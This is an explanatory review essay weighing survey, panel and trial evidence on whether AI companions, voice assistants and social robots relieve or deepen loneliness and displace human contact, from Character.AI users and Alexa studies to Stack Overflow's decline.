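*Living with AI Companions* came after another paper by the same team, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), which surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), 244 of those users also donated their chat transcripts.

Just under 12% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, rather than productivity, entertainment or curiosity. Yet slightly more than half described their chatbots in terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner", and over 80% of the donated chats focused on emotional and social support. People who donated their chats may differ from those who refused, so the 80% may not hold for all users. But a survey that asks only for a main reason will probably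 miss a lot of use for companionship.

People who used the chatbots more intensely seemed to have higher wellbeing, but this may partly reflect how the researchers measured intensity. Their scale covers daily time and agreement with statements such as "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots". Someone who agrees with that statement is enthusiastic about the app and probably has people to tell. Stanford HAI reports that intense users who took pride in their use, or found it meaningful, scored well on wellbeing.

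Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, intense chatbot use was associated with lower wellbeing, especially when companionship was their main motive. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with the chatbots also had lower wellbeing, although confiding in other people is usually associated with higher wellbeing. The researchers suspect this is because chatbots cannot confide in return and may respond badly to emotional messages.

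The result on confiding has a simpler explanation. The sensitive subjects included emotional distress, drug use and suicidal thoughts. People who are suicidal have lower wellbeing than others, and they also have more of these things to disclose. The same correlation would appear even if the chatbot had helped each of them a little. Diyi Yang, who leads the lab, told Stanford HAI that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey cannot show that, because it measured people only once and did not record how lonely they were before.

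### How repeated surveys can show what came first

People were already talking to each other less before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so comparing people today with people before chatbots would not solve the problem. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis by Valeria Pfeifer of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people in 22 studies. The number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, a total drop of 28%.

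Researchers instead survey the same people several times and fit a cross-lagged panel model, which consists of two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use + chance

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness + chance

The coefficient b compares people who were equally lonely at one survey but used chatbots different amounts. It is positive if the heavier users are lonelier at the next survey, which means chatbot use came before the extra loneliness. The coefficient d compares people who used chatbots the same amount but differed in loneliness. It is positive if the lonelier people use chatbots more at the next survey, which means lonely people are turning to chatbots. Both coefficients can be positive at once.

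The basic model cannot fully separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people, as Hu (2026) points out in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*. For example, shy people might always be lonelier than others and always use chatbots more. That lasting difference can make b or d positive even if nobody's chatbot use ever affected their loneliness.

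A refinement called the random-intercept model handles this by estimating each person's usual level and studying departures from it. Suppose a woman usually rates her isolation at 3 out of 7 and talks to a chatbot twice a week. In spring she uses it four times a week but feels no more isolated than usual, and by autumn her isolation has risen to 4. Her answers would count towards b. If her isolation had risen in spring and her chatbot use in autumn, they would count towards d. One person's answers could follow either pattern by chance, so the model requires many people and at least three surveys.

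*The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied this refined model to 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 to 98, surveyed four times between 2011 and 2022. Using the internet socially predicted slightly less loneliness at the next survey (a standardised coefficient of −0.07), while loneliness did not predict later internet use. So the method can detect an effect that runs in only one direction. The result also offers a comparison for chatbots, since social internet use normally involves other people.

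Neither version of the model can rule out a change between surveys, such as a slide into depression, that increases both chatbot use and isolation.

### A year of surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, studied whether using chatbots for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts such use. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that they surveyed 2,149 adults up to four times, four months apart. Half lived in Britain and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Each time, participants reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots socially, for example to get advice on a life decision, have regular conversations or find company. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

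The researchers measured loneliness in two ways. One was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt. The other was a broader measure of how socially connected they were. The results differed:

| Measure | Did people who felt worse use chatbots more four months later? | Did people who used chatbots more feel worse four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
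| Social connection | Yes | No significant change |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse, since that pattern appeared with both measures. It also means that some of the correlation in single surveys, perhaps most of it, arises because lonelier people choose to use chatbots socially.

Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that feelings of isolation can shift within months, whereas a sense of being connected is closer to a stable self-image, which she would not expect chatbots to reshape. She expects the changes to be fairly subtle. Her explanation is reasonable, but the findings could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Testing two measures in two directions gives researchers four opportunities to find an effect, and the result that would be most worrying depends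 on a single question.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent. People who had been through a break-up tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more. Break-ups could have caused both loneliness and chatbot use, so this result makes it a little more credible that chatbot use itself contributes to loneliness. However, people might still turn to a chatbot for a few weeks after a break-up and stop before the next survey.

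Only 979 people answered all four surveys, and about 700 answered just one or two. If people who became very isolated were more likely to stop answering, the surveys would underestimate how much isolation and chatbot use rise together.

#### Whether loneliness and chatbot use feed each other

If isolation increases chatbot use and chatbot use increases isolation, a lonely person could end up in a loop, but the effect could be very small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rise of one standard deviation in isolation increases chatbot use by 0.1 standard deviations four months later, and that a rise of one standard deviation in chatbot use increases isolation by 0.05 standard deviations four months after that. The original rise in isolation would then add 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 standard deviations of isolation after eight months, which is too little to notice. The coefficients would have to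 be much larger for the loop to keep people isolated.

The average frequency of social chatbot use did not change significantly over the year, so the surveys show no sign of a self-reinforcing loop in the population as a whole. A small group could still be getting steadily worse while others lose interest.

In the French trial, people randomly assigned to have personal conversations with AI became lonelier, which supports the second half of the loop with a stronger design. Folk and Dunn add that people who already feel isolated are the most likely to have such conversations by choice.

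### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users from September 2024 to May 2026. All participants had used the platform for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using the chatbots.

The researchers measured how intensely people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to confide in them. Intensity at the first survey predicted all three a year later, with coefficients of 0.43 for intensity, 0.32 for companionship and 0.28 for confiding. People who used the chatbots heavily for any purpose were therefore more likely to be using them for companionship a year later. This fits Shi and colleagues' theory that people gradually come to confide in software through habit, but people already inclined to confide may also have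 used the chatbots more from the start.

The reverse link is less certain. People who initially chose companionship as their main purpose used the chatbots 0.40 standard deviations more intensely a year later. When the researchers instead identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their chatbots, the coefficient fell to 0.03 and could easily have been due to chance.

#### Less time with people

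At the follow-up, the researchers also asked how much time people had spent with others in person on an average day in the past week. People more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. As in Zhao and colleagues' mediation analysis, multiplying the coefficients for these two links gives the indirect link between engagement and wellbeing through contact. For intensity, it is −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024. The last column of the table shows the links between engagement and wellbeing that remain after accounting for contact, none of which was statistically significant.

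| Measure of engagement | Engagement and in-person contact | Contact and wellbeing | Indirect link | Remaining link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Confiding | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The indirect link to wellbeing is tiny. If every step were causal, a one-standard-deviation increase in engagement would move someone from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th through loss of contact. The drop in in-person contact itself would be larger, from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. The gap in contact between men and women was somewhat bigger than that, with a coefficient of −0.22 for men. If isolation matters in its own right, the fall in contact deserves more attention than the effect on wellbeing.

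Zhang and colleagues' coefficients do not support the claim in their abstract that lower in-person contact "mainly" explained the links between engagement and wellbeing. For intensity, the indirect link through in-person contact is −0.024, less than a third of the total of about −0.084, and the proportions for companionship and confiding are similar. The remaining links are more than twice as large as the indirect ones. They are not statistically significant, but with 439 people, a link of −0.06 can easily miss significance without being zero.

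The measures of contact and wellbeing also overlap. Three of the six wellbeing questions were about loneliness, belonging and support from other people, so seeing others more would probably raise a person's score even if it didn't improve their mood.

#### What the timing leaves open

The follow-up lasted a year, but the displacement analysis takes its measures of engagement, contact and wellbeing from the second survey alone. The researchers did not ask about in-person contact in the first survey, so they cannot tell whether users saw less of their friends after taking up Character.AI or already saw little of them.

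Only the engagement scores from the first survey clearly came before the outcome. They did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, after accounting for wellbeing at the start and engagement at the follow-up (for intensity, −0.03, p = 0.509). Higher intensity in the first survey predicted lower wellbeing only through intensity at the follow-up, and that indirect link was also about −0.03.

To check whether timing mattered, the researchers simulated engagement at points between the two surveys by mixing each person's first and second scores in different proportions. Higher engagement was linked to lower wellbeing in every mix, but the link weakened as they gave the first survey more weight. This may be because recent use matters more than use a year earlier, or because people turn to chatbots when they already feel bad. The simulated scores add no information beyond the two surveys, so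 they can't show which explanation is right.

Dropout was 62.9%, mainly because people had left Prolific, the site where the researchers recruited them. Those who came back had started with lower wellbeing and less intense use than those who did not, so the averages are misleading. Agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" averaged 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who answered the second, but much of the difference may reflect who came back. The researchers adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, which helps only as far as their model captured why people left.

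Contact and mental health may also move in opposite directions. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which companions that mimicked emotional intelligence improved users' mental health but harmed their offline connections. In that research, both effects were stronger through augmented reality, which places digital images in the user's surroundings, than through plain text. A wellbeing score that combines mood with questions about relationships could hide this split, because better mood would offset worse relationships.

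### Do isolated people lose the most?

In September 2026, three researchers in Singapore, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, published "How AI companions could deepen social inequality". According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they argue that people with strong families and friendships use companion chatbots to support those relationships, for instance by practising a difficult conversation or calming down until a friend is free. People without such ties use the chatbot in place of human company, so they get less practice with people, their social skills decline, and they become even more isolated. The same product would therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

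The paper is a framework built on existing research, with no new data. It revives the "rich get richer" idea from research on the early internet.

An experiment by Dunn and colleagues, described by the Association for Psychological Science, supports the view that chatbots can encourage human contact. The researchers asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the real conversation. However, this benefit is limited to people who have someone to have that conversation with.

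There is also good evidence that people with less company are more likely to look for it in a chatbot. Character.AI users with smaller social networks were more likely to give companionship as their main motive, and in Folk and Dunn's surveys isolation came before greater social use of chatbots. SmarterArticles also cites a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom reported loneliness. But this does not mean that using a chatbot for company leaves people worse off. In the Replika survey, thirty students said without prompting that the chatbot had stopped them thinking about suicide. If even a few of them were right, Replika helped some very lonely people a great deal.

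#### Evidence from students and older adults

Hu tested whether support from other people affects the link between feeling supported by chatbots and loneliness. About 1,200 students at Chinese vocational colleges answered three surveys over one semester. They rated how supported they felt while using AI chat tools, with statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for". Among students who reported strong support from family and friends at the start, those who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third. The link was not significant among students with little human support.

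These results match half of the pattern that the inequality argument predicts. The well-connected students seemed to gain, while the others had no measurable gain and no clear loss. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about social situations at the next survey, and that anxiety in turn predicted more loneliness.

Hu's study did not measure whether students spent less time with people, and the refined model, which separates out each person's usual level, failed to produce a solution. The depression figures are also hard to reconcile. The average score barely changed between the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), and the spread was similar, yet the share of students above the screening threshold rose from 55.0% to 72.9%.

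Older adults in Guangzhou showed the opposite pattern. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over, 168 of whom used AI for company, for reassurance or to share their feelings. Among people with an average number of human ties, these users scored 1.18 points lower than similar non-users on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. The gap was larger among people with relatively few ties (1.61 points) than among those with many (0.67 points).

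The gaps are too large to be the effect of chatbots alone. A difference of 1.18 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, nearly three times the drop in loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues measured straight after a fifteen-minute chat. The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot rule out that older people who were less lonely to begin with were more willing to try a chatbot. Chen and colleagues also recruited at health centres and community activities, so they would have missed many people who rarely leave home.

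*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study that measured loneliness in older people twice. Among 291 who lived alone, frequent use of an AI smart speaker was associated with an improvement in loneliness two months later. Measuring twice gives better evidence than a single survey, but people chose how often to use the speaker.

#### Why the surveys disagree

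The surveys in China and the United States made different comparisons, which could explain much of the conflict between their findings. Chen and colleagues compared users with non-users, whereas the Character.AI surveys recruited only users and compared the more engaged with the less engaged. Having a chatbot could make isolated people less lonely than having none, while the heaviest users among them remain the loneliest.

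Chen and colleagues found that users were less lonely than non-users. Among users, however, each extra point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness, even after accounting for how often they used AI and how many people they knew. The scale included statements such as "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI". Two people may therefore use a chatbot equally often while only one depends on it. As with confiding, the loneliness may have come before the dependence.

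Age may matter too, as Dunn suggested when she contrasted students with isolated older adults, but none of these surveys compared the two groups directly.

No one has tested the inequality argument's central prediction, that the gap between connected and isolated people widens over time. A test would require measuring people's human ties before they start using a chatbot and again afterwards. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only once, and they list loneliness and offline support among the factors for future research. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

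A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning chatbots to both connected and isolated people, but it would have to be very large. With equal numbers in each group, it would need roughly 12,560 people to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the effects on the two groups. That is four times as many as it takes to detect a single effect of that size, and about as many as enrolled in the French trial.

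## Field studies of voice assistants in the home

After her trial with students, Elizabeth Dunn suggested that if chatbots help anyone, they may help isolated older people. Research with older people living alone has mostly used voice assistants and small robots instead of text chatbots. Families also have voice assistants at home, where a child can ask Alexa a question while a parent is nearby.

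### How a speaker in a room differs from a chat window

A smart speaker listens constantly for a wake word such as "Alexa". *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of Smart Speakers in Behavioral Intervention Research* explains that the device does not store or send what it hears before that word. Once it hears the word, it records the request and sends it to the maker's servers, which work out what the person said.

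Anyone in the room can hear what a person asks a voice assistant and what it answers. This probably discourages people from confiding in it, since even ChatGPT users confided more when they typed than when they spoke. But it also lets others join in. In *Feasibility of a Voice-Enabled Medical Diary App (SpeakHealth) for Caregivers of Children*, a parent liked the idea of the whole family hearing medical news together, instead of one parent looking it up and repeating it to the others.

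Many smart speakers can also place calls, so people can use the same device to talk to a machine or to reach another person. Until recently, the speakers themselves had limited ability to converse. *Better Data from AI Users* describes them as used mainly for simple commands and short, repetitive exchanges, such as playing music and checking the weather. A speaker of that kind could replace a quick question to someone in the kitchen, but could hardly replace a long conversation.

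### Alexa with people who live alone

Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, gave Alexa devices to 34 people aged 50 to 98 (average age 77) who lived alone in independent living facilities in the United States. The researchers asked them to use Alexa for at least thirty minutes a day for twelve weeks, on a morning, afternoon and evening timetable. Participants greeted the device, asked it for jokes and riddles, meditated, played a guessing game, listened to music and called people they already knew. They completed about eight or nine activities a day.

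The average answer to the UCLA Loneliness Scale's four-point questions fell from 1.85 to 1.65. On the full scale, that is a drop from 37 to 33, or about a third of a standard deviation. (The paper also gives an average change of 0.27 per question, which does not match those two averages.)

Eighteen participants had an Echo Dot, which only plays sound, and sixteen had an Echo Show, which also has a screen for video. The median fall was 0.45 with the Echo Show and 0.15 with the Echo Dot, equivalent to nine and three points on the full scale.

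Everyone in the study had an Alexa, so the study cannot show how much of the fall would have happened without one. The researchers collected their data just after many American towns and cities relaxed COVID-19 restrictions, when people could see more of each other whether or not they had a speaker. The comparison between devices is somewhat stronger, because both groups used Alexa. But the researchers assigned devices by building, so that neighbours would have the same kind, and a friendlier building could have produced the same gap.

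Members of the team had also run two smaller studies with people aged 75 or over. Jones, Hanus and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults*, gave an Echo to 16 people for eight weeks. Yan, Johnson and Jones (2024), in *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*, gave one to 15 people for four weeks. These studies also had no comparison group without the device.

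### Company from the device or from relatives

Jones and colleagues explain the advantage of video mainly with the theory that people learn more when they can both see and hear something, because the brain uses separate channels for sight and sound. Having both may help more as memory and attention decline. They also suggest that seeing facial expressions and body language gave people a stronger sense of connection.

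A simpler explanation is that the Echo Show turned phone calls into video calls. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a participant, Richard, who was in his sixties and had never married. He video-called his niece while she was working on a combine harvester. "He hadn't seen her in such a long time," Valerie Jones, who led the study, told Bennett.

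If calls like this account for much of the improvement, Alexa helped by connecting participants with other people rather than replacing them. Participants had an easy way to call someone and were told to do so. Their sense of support from other people also rose, especially with video. Those whose sense of support grew most tended to have the largest falls in loneliness (r = −0.39), although this correlation was not significant within either group alone. Comparing people who called often with people who rarely did would have been a more direct test, but the paper does not do this, even though the device logs identified phone calls separately.

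*I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone* (Tang, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 people who lived alone and had never owned a voice assistant. Each had an Echo Dot for eight weeks. Their scores on a short loneliness questionnaire improved from 6.62 to 7.92, on a scale from 3 to 9 where higher means less lonely. Yet twelve of the 13 said in interviews that their sense of social connection had not changed, and all of them described the Echo mainly as a useful tool. *The Influence of the Amazon Echo Dot on Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Suzuki, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a short report on the same project, also found that most participants did not think the device had significantly reduced their loneliness.

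The researchers' attention may explain the better scores, because at least two of them visited each participant before and after the eight weeks, and the team checked in every week. Tang and colleagues do not claim that the device reduced loneliness.

The title of their paper comes from a participant who received a personal greeting from Alexa and wanted to keep talking. Others struggled to find the right words for commands. One woman learned that "cancel the alarm" deleted a repeating alarm, while "turn off the alarm" only stopped it ringing. Still, twelve participants liked having a voice around the house. *Like another human being in the room* (2024), Astell and Clayton's case study of smart speakers in supported accommodation, takes its title from a resident who felt much the same.

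Some of the clearest social benefits in Tang and colleagues' interviews came from family visits. Children and grandchildren showed participants what the Echo could do, and one participant described an impromptu dance party with a son and grandson. People without family to visit them would miss this benefit even if the speaker worked well.

### ElliQ and its satisfaction figures

ElliQ is a tabletop robot that Intuition Robotics designed for older people. It has a lamp-like head that turns towards the user and a touch screen for games and video calls. It starts conversations several times a day, whereas an ordinary smart speaker waits for its wake word. Fortune (2023) interviewed a New York widow who wondered whether she could have got through the months after her husband's death without it. When she fell at home, ElliQ heard her and rang a neighbour, then her daughter in another state.

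The best-known figures on ElliQ come from surveys of its users. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, a paper written partly by the maker's staff, reported on 173 people who had used the robot for at least thirty days:

- 80% agreed that having ElliQ around eased their loneliness.
- 74% thought their lives had become better or much better since it arrived.
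- 56% agreed that it helped them connect to other people.

Intuition Robotics asked 278 users to take the survey, and those who replied had used the robot on more days than those who did not. If none of the people who did not reply felt less lonely, the share of users feeling less lonely would fall from 80% to about 50%. The robot also presented the survey, and some people may have been reluctant to tell a companion that it had not helped.

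New York State's Office for the Aging, which gives ElliQ to older residents, reported an even higher figure. Broadbent and colleagues write that the agency found a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users, but this seems to be the share of people who reported any reduction. *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (Gardner, 2026) gives the maker's version, in which 95% of participants reported less loneliness and 75% felt more socially connected. That 95% counts any improvement equally, however small.

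None of these surveys included people without a robot. Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step would be a randomised trial with "half with ElliQ and half with something else". Baycrest has already run a smaller version of this, registered as *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, which randomly assigned people aged 70 or over to have ElliQ for eight weeks or to wait eight weeks for it. The trial enrolled 54 people, short of its target of 100. The registry lists it as complete, but its results do not seem to have been published.

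In October 2026 the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting people for another eight-week study of ElliQ at home. Its lead researcher, Melissa Morrow, wants to learn how people use the robot and what doesn't fit into their day. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites users who found the robot's unprompted talk intrusive or patronising, and some who felt it threatened their independence. Broadbent and colleagues think ElliQ suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active.

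### A controlled trial with people behind the robot

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, ran a randomised trial in and around Tokyo with 73 lonely people who lived alone. Half had a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, for four weeks, and the other half had none until the trial ended. Among the 68 who finished, whose average age was 82, loneliness fell by 3.7 points on the UCLA scale with the robot and by 0.6 without it. The difference was 3.1 points (uncertainty range 0.4 to 5.9), or about 0.3 standard deviations. Wellbeing also improved.

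But trained human operators wrote BOCCO emo's side of these conversations. Participants left voice messages, the operators replied at any hour, and the robot read the replies aloud. Relatives could also send messages through it. Murayama and Takase think the results probably apply to automated robots, because users of those report similar experiences. That seems optimistic, since participants said that knowing a person had written the words made the exchanges feel authentic, and in the Canadian student trial, texting a stranger reduced loneliness while texting a chatbot did not. The Japanese trial is better evidence that lonely people benefit from human contact through a robot than that they benefit from talking to an automated one.

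In the trial, contact with friends, neighbours and relatives barely changed in either group from about 37 occasions a month. The trial therefore found no sign that the robot reduced contact with other people, but it had so few participants that it could have missed a loss of seven contacts a month, around a fifth of the total.

*Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, a later analysis of the same trial that covered both groups' time with the robot, found larger falls in loneliness among people with less social contact and among those who were lonelier at the start. This is the opposite of the prediction that isolated people lose most from artificial company. However, very high loneliness scores tend to fall somewhat when measured again, even without an intervention, and these isolated people were partly talking to human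 operators.

Results for other robots are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, depression and social isolation improved relative to the control group. In a study of Hyodol, another care robot, loneliness scores fell in some groups of users, but the changes could have been due to chance.

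Reviews reach different conclusions partly because they count different kinds of evidence. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* found significant falls in loneliness in six of nine studies. It included Jones and colleagues' study and labelled the people with an audio-only Alexa as the control group, although they were also using an AI assistant. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found no significant benefit over control groups when it combined three randomised trials that measured loneliness. Three small trials could easily miss a modest effect, but the contrast between the two reviews is a reason to distrust improvements in studies where everyone had the device.

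### Assistants rebuilt on language models

Many complaints about older smart speakers involve tasks that language models do well, such as handling loose phrasing and keeping track of the previous sentence. An Alexa rebuilt on a language model might therefore be better company. It would also be a closer substitute for a person, so findings about the old Echo, whether of benefit or harm, may not apply to it.

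Research on the newer assistants has just begun. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a project that is placing Echo Dots in the apartments of older people who live independently within an assisted living community. Residents talk to "Robin", a program that connects the speaker to a language model on the researchers' servers, and they can still use Alexa's usual features. The deployment is at an early stage and has produced no results on loneliness.

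The scoping review also covers interviews with 17 older people in London and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a companion robot with a language model. They saw its potential as company but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation and the robot replacing human contact. Because the interviews recorded reactions to a design, they don't show whether people with such a robot would spend less time with others.

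### Children and smart speakers

Unlike people who live alone, children often have someone in the room whom a smart speaker could replace. In a 2019 US survey cited in *A Perspective on Building Ethical Datasets for Children's Conversational Agents*, 31% of children aged 8 to 12 had access to a voice assistant at home.

Children talk to these devices somewhat differently than they talk to people. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* reports an experiment in which school-age children and adults spoke to a real smart speaker and to a person. Both age groups used longer, higher-pitched utterances with the device. They may have done so because they expected it to mishear them, so the result does not show what the children thought the device was.

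Parents have wondered whether children should say "please" to Alexa, and a common fear is that giving it orders will make them rude to people. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), summarising earlier observations, reports that children often speak politely to voice assistants and sometimes describe them as part of the family. Some children insult them, but *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) calls the evidence for this anecdotal. This research covers how children address the device, not how they later treat other people, so the fear remains a prediction. *A Perspective on Building Ethical Datasets for Children's Conversational Agents* sets out the hope that children will learn from conversational agents as they do from other children, but this is also an argument rather than a finding.

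Less is known about whether voice assistants answer questions that children might otherwise ask a parent. *Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations* lists general knowledge among the common uses of voice assistants in families, along with music, audiobooks and the weather. But the list does not show how many general knowledge questions a parent would otherwise have answered. To find out, researchers would have to record how often children ask their parents questions before and after the family gets a smart speaker.

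*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* cites 2020 work by Erin Beneteau and colleagues suggesting that Alexa may replace some of the lullabies and stories parents would have provided. *Using Consumer Perceptions of a Voice-Activated Speaker Device as an Educational Tool* collects buyers' reviews of a Chinese smart speaker. One parent was delighted that the speaker could talk to their child all day, while an older buyer wrote that a grandson now wanted to visit all the time to sing along with it. Reviews by satisfied customers can't show whether the speaker more often replaces time with family or encourages it.

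Speakers have also prompted family conversation by mishearing children, which they often do. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* describes parents stepping in to rephrase a request or take over. An assistant that understood a four-year-old the first time would be less frustrating, but it would give parents one less reason to join in.

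## Records from communities where people ask each other for help

Some online communities have for years kept every question anyone posted, so researchers can count the questions without relying on people's memories. Few families could say how often a child asked a parent something before they had a smart speaker. People in these communities also wrote their messages for each other, so they couldn't adjust them to please a researcher.

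The records rarely show why people acted as they did. A programmer who stops posting questions may be asking ChatGPT or a colleague instead, or may have changed jobs. Each record also covers only one community, so a drop in questions there means less human contact only if people are not asking other people elsewhere.

### The fall of Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions, strangers answer them, and readers vote on both. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared its weekly posts with those of four sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, many of whom could not officially use ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because the first version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics. They used a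 method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change at the four sites from the change at Stack Overflow over the same weeks. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the sites equally, such as a holiday.

In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites, and by about 25% towards the end of that period. The weekly total had been falling by about 7,000 posts a year before ChatGPT, then dropped from around 60,000 to 40,000 in half a year. Questions alone fell by about 10% relative to the other sites, which could have been chance. The other sites probably lost some posts to ChatGPT too, so the true effect may be larger.

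Stack Overflow received 1,442 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,204 in March 2014, its busiest month, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The yearly total fell from 1.34 million in 2022 to about 109,000 in 2025.

ChatGPT cannot explain all of the decline, since yearly questions had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, also points to a 2023 strike by the site's moderators and changes to its rules on AI content. The site was also unwelcoming to many newcomers. In research cited by PPC Land, 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or given unexplained negative votes. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) suggests that feeling judged on Stack Overflow may have pushed some people towards AI, in which case the site's unfriendliness added to ChatGPT's effect.

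#### Which questions and people disappeared

The number of basic questions fell much more than the number of advanced ones after ChatGPT's release. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The number of advanced questions still fell, because the total number of questions on the site dropped by more than 90% between 2022 and 2025.

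Researchers disagree about whether newcomers left first. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that the accounts still asking questions were increasingly old, and concluded that newer users had left. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time posters fell only about 8% relative to the comparison sites, while posts by people who had posted between one and a hundred times fell just over a fifth. The two teams may have counted different people as new, since someone can open an account and read for years before posting a first question.

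How much human company programmers lost is also debatable. In a typical Stack Overflow exchange, one stranger answered another's question and the two never spoke again. Burtch and colleagues ran the same analysis on Reddit forums covering the same programming topics, where people chat more, and found no decline. They think Reddit's social ties protected those forums. Their data ended in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out, so a slower decline could have followed. But if they are right, people gave up only the exchanges that offered information without company.

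### Students and colleagues who ask AI first

Classmates and colleagues have more to lose than strangers do, because they see each other again. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that help from other students now often came through AI. One student, who avoided using ChatGPT herself, asked her friends for a hint and received code from ChatGPT. Another noticed that people who admitted they were struggling were told to "just ChatGPT that instead".

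Students' accounts support the idea that people can lose contact because others use AI. Eleven students had noticed effects on their learning community, such as more isolation. One said that every class used to have a Discord group full of homework questions, and that the groups still existed but hardly anyone talked in them. A fourth-year student on the board of an honour society saw less contact between beginners and experienced students.

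Hou and colleagues call these changes anecdotal. They asked students directly how AI was affecting their community, which may have encouraged the students to blame AI for changes with other causes. They did not collect message records from those Discord groups, which would have been a useful check.

In an earlier paper by the same group, *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (2024), some students said they did not want to burden classmates with frequent requests for help. They valued the friendships that came from struggling through assignments together, but a student with one small question may not think that whom they ask will affect a friendship.

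#### At work

Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, tested whether using AI makes people less inclined to consult a colleague. They asked 248 office workers in the United States, all regular AI users, to imagine doing a series of tasks with or without AI. After each task, participants rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. Their average rating was 0.24 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, when they imagined using AI.

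The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by checking a piece of work (0.26). The drops for seeking reassurance (0.17) and looking up information (0.12) were smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants were already less inclined to consult a colleague about factual questions, which may be why the drop there was not the largest.

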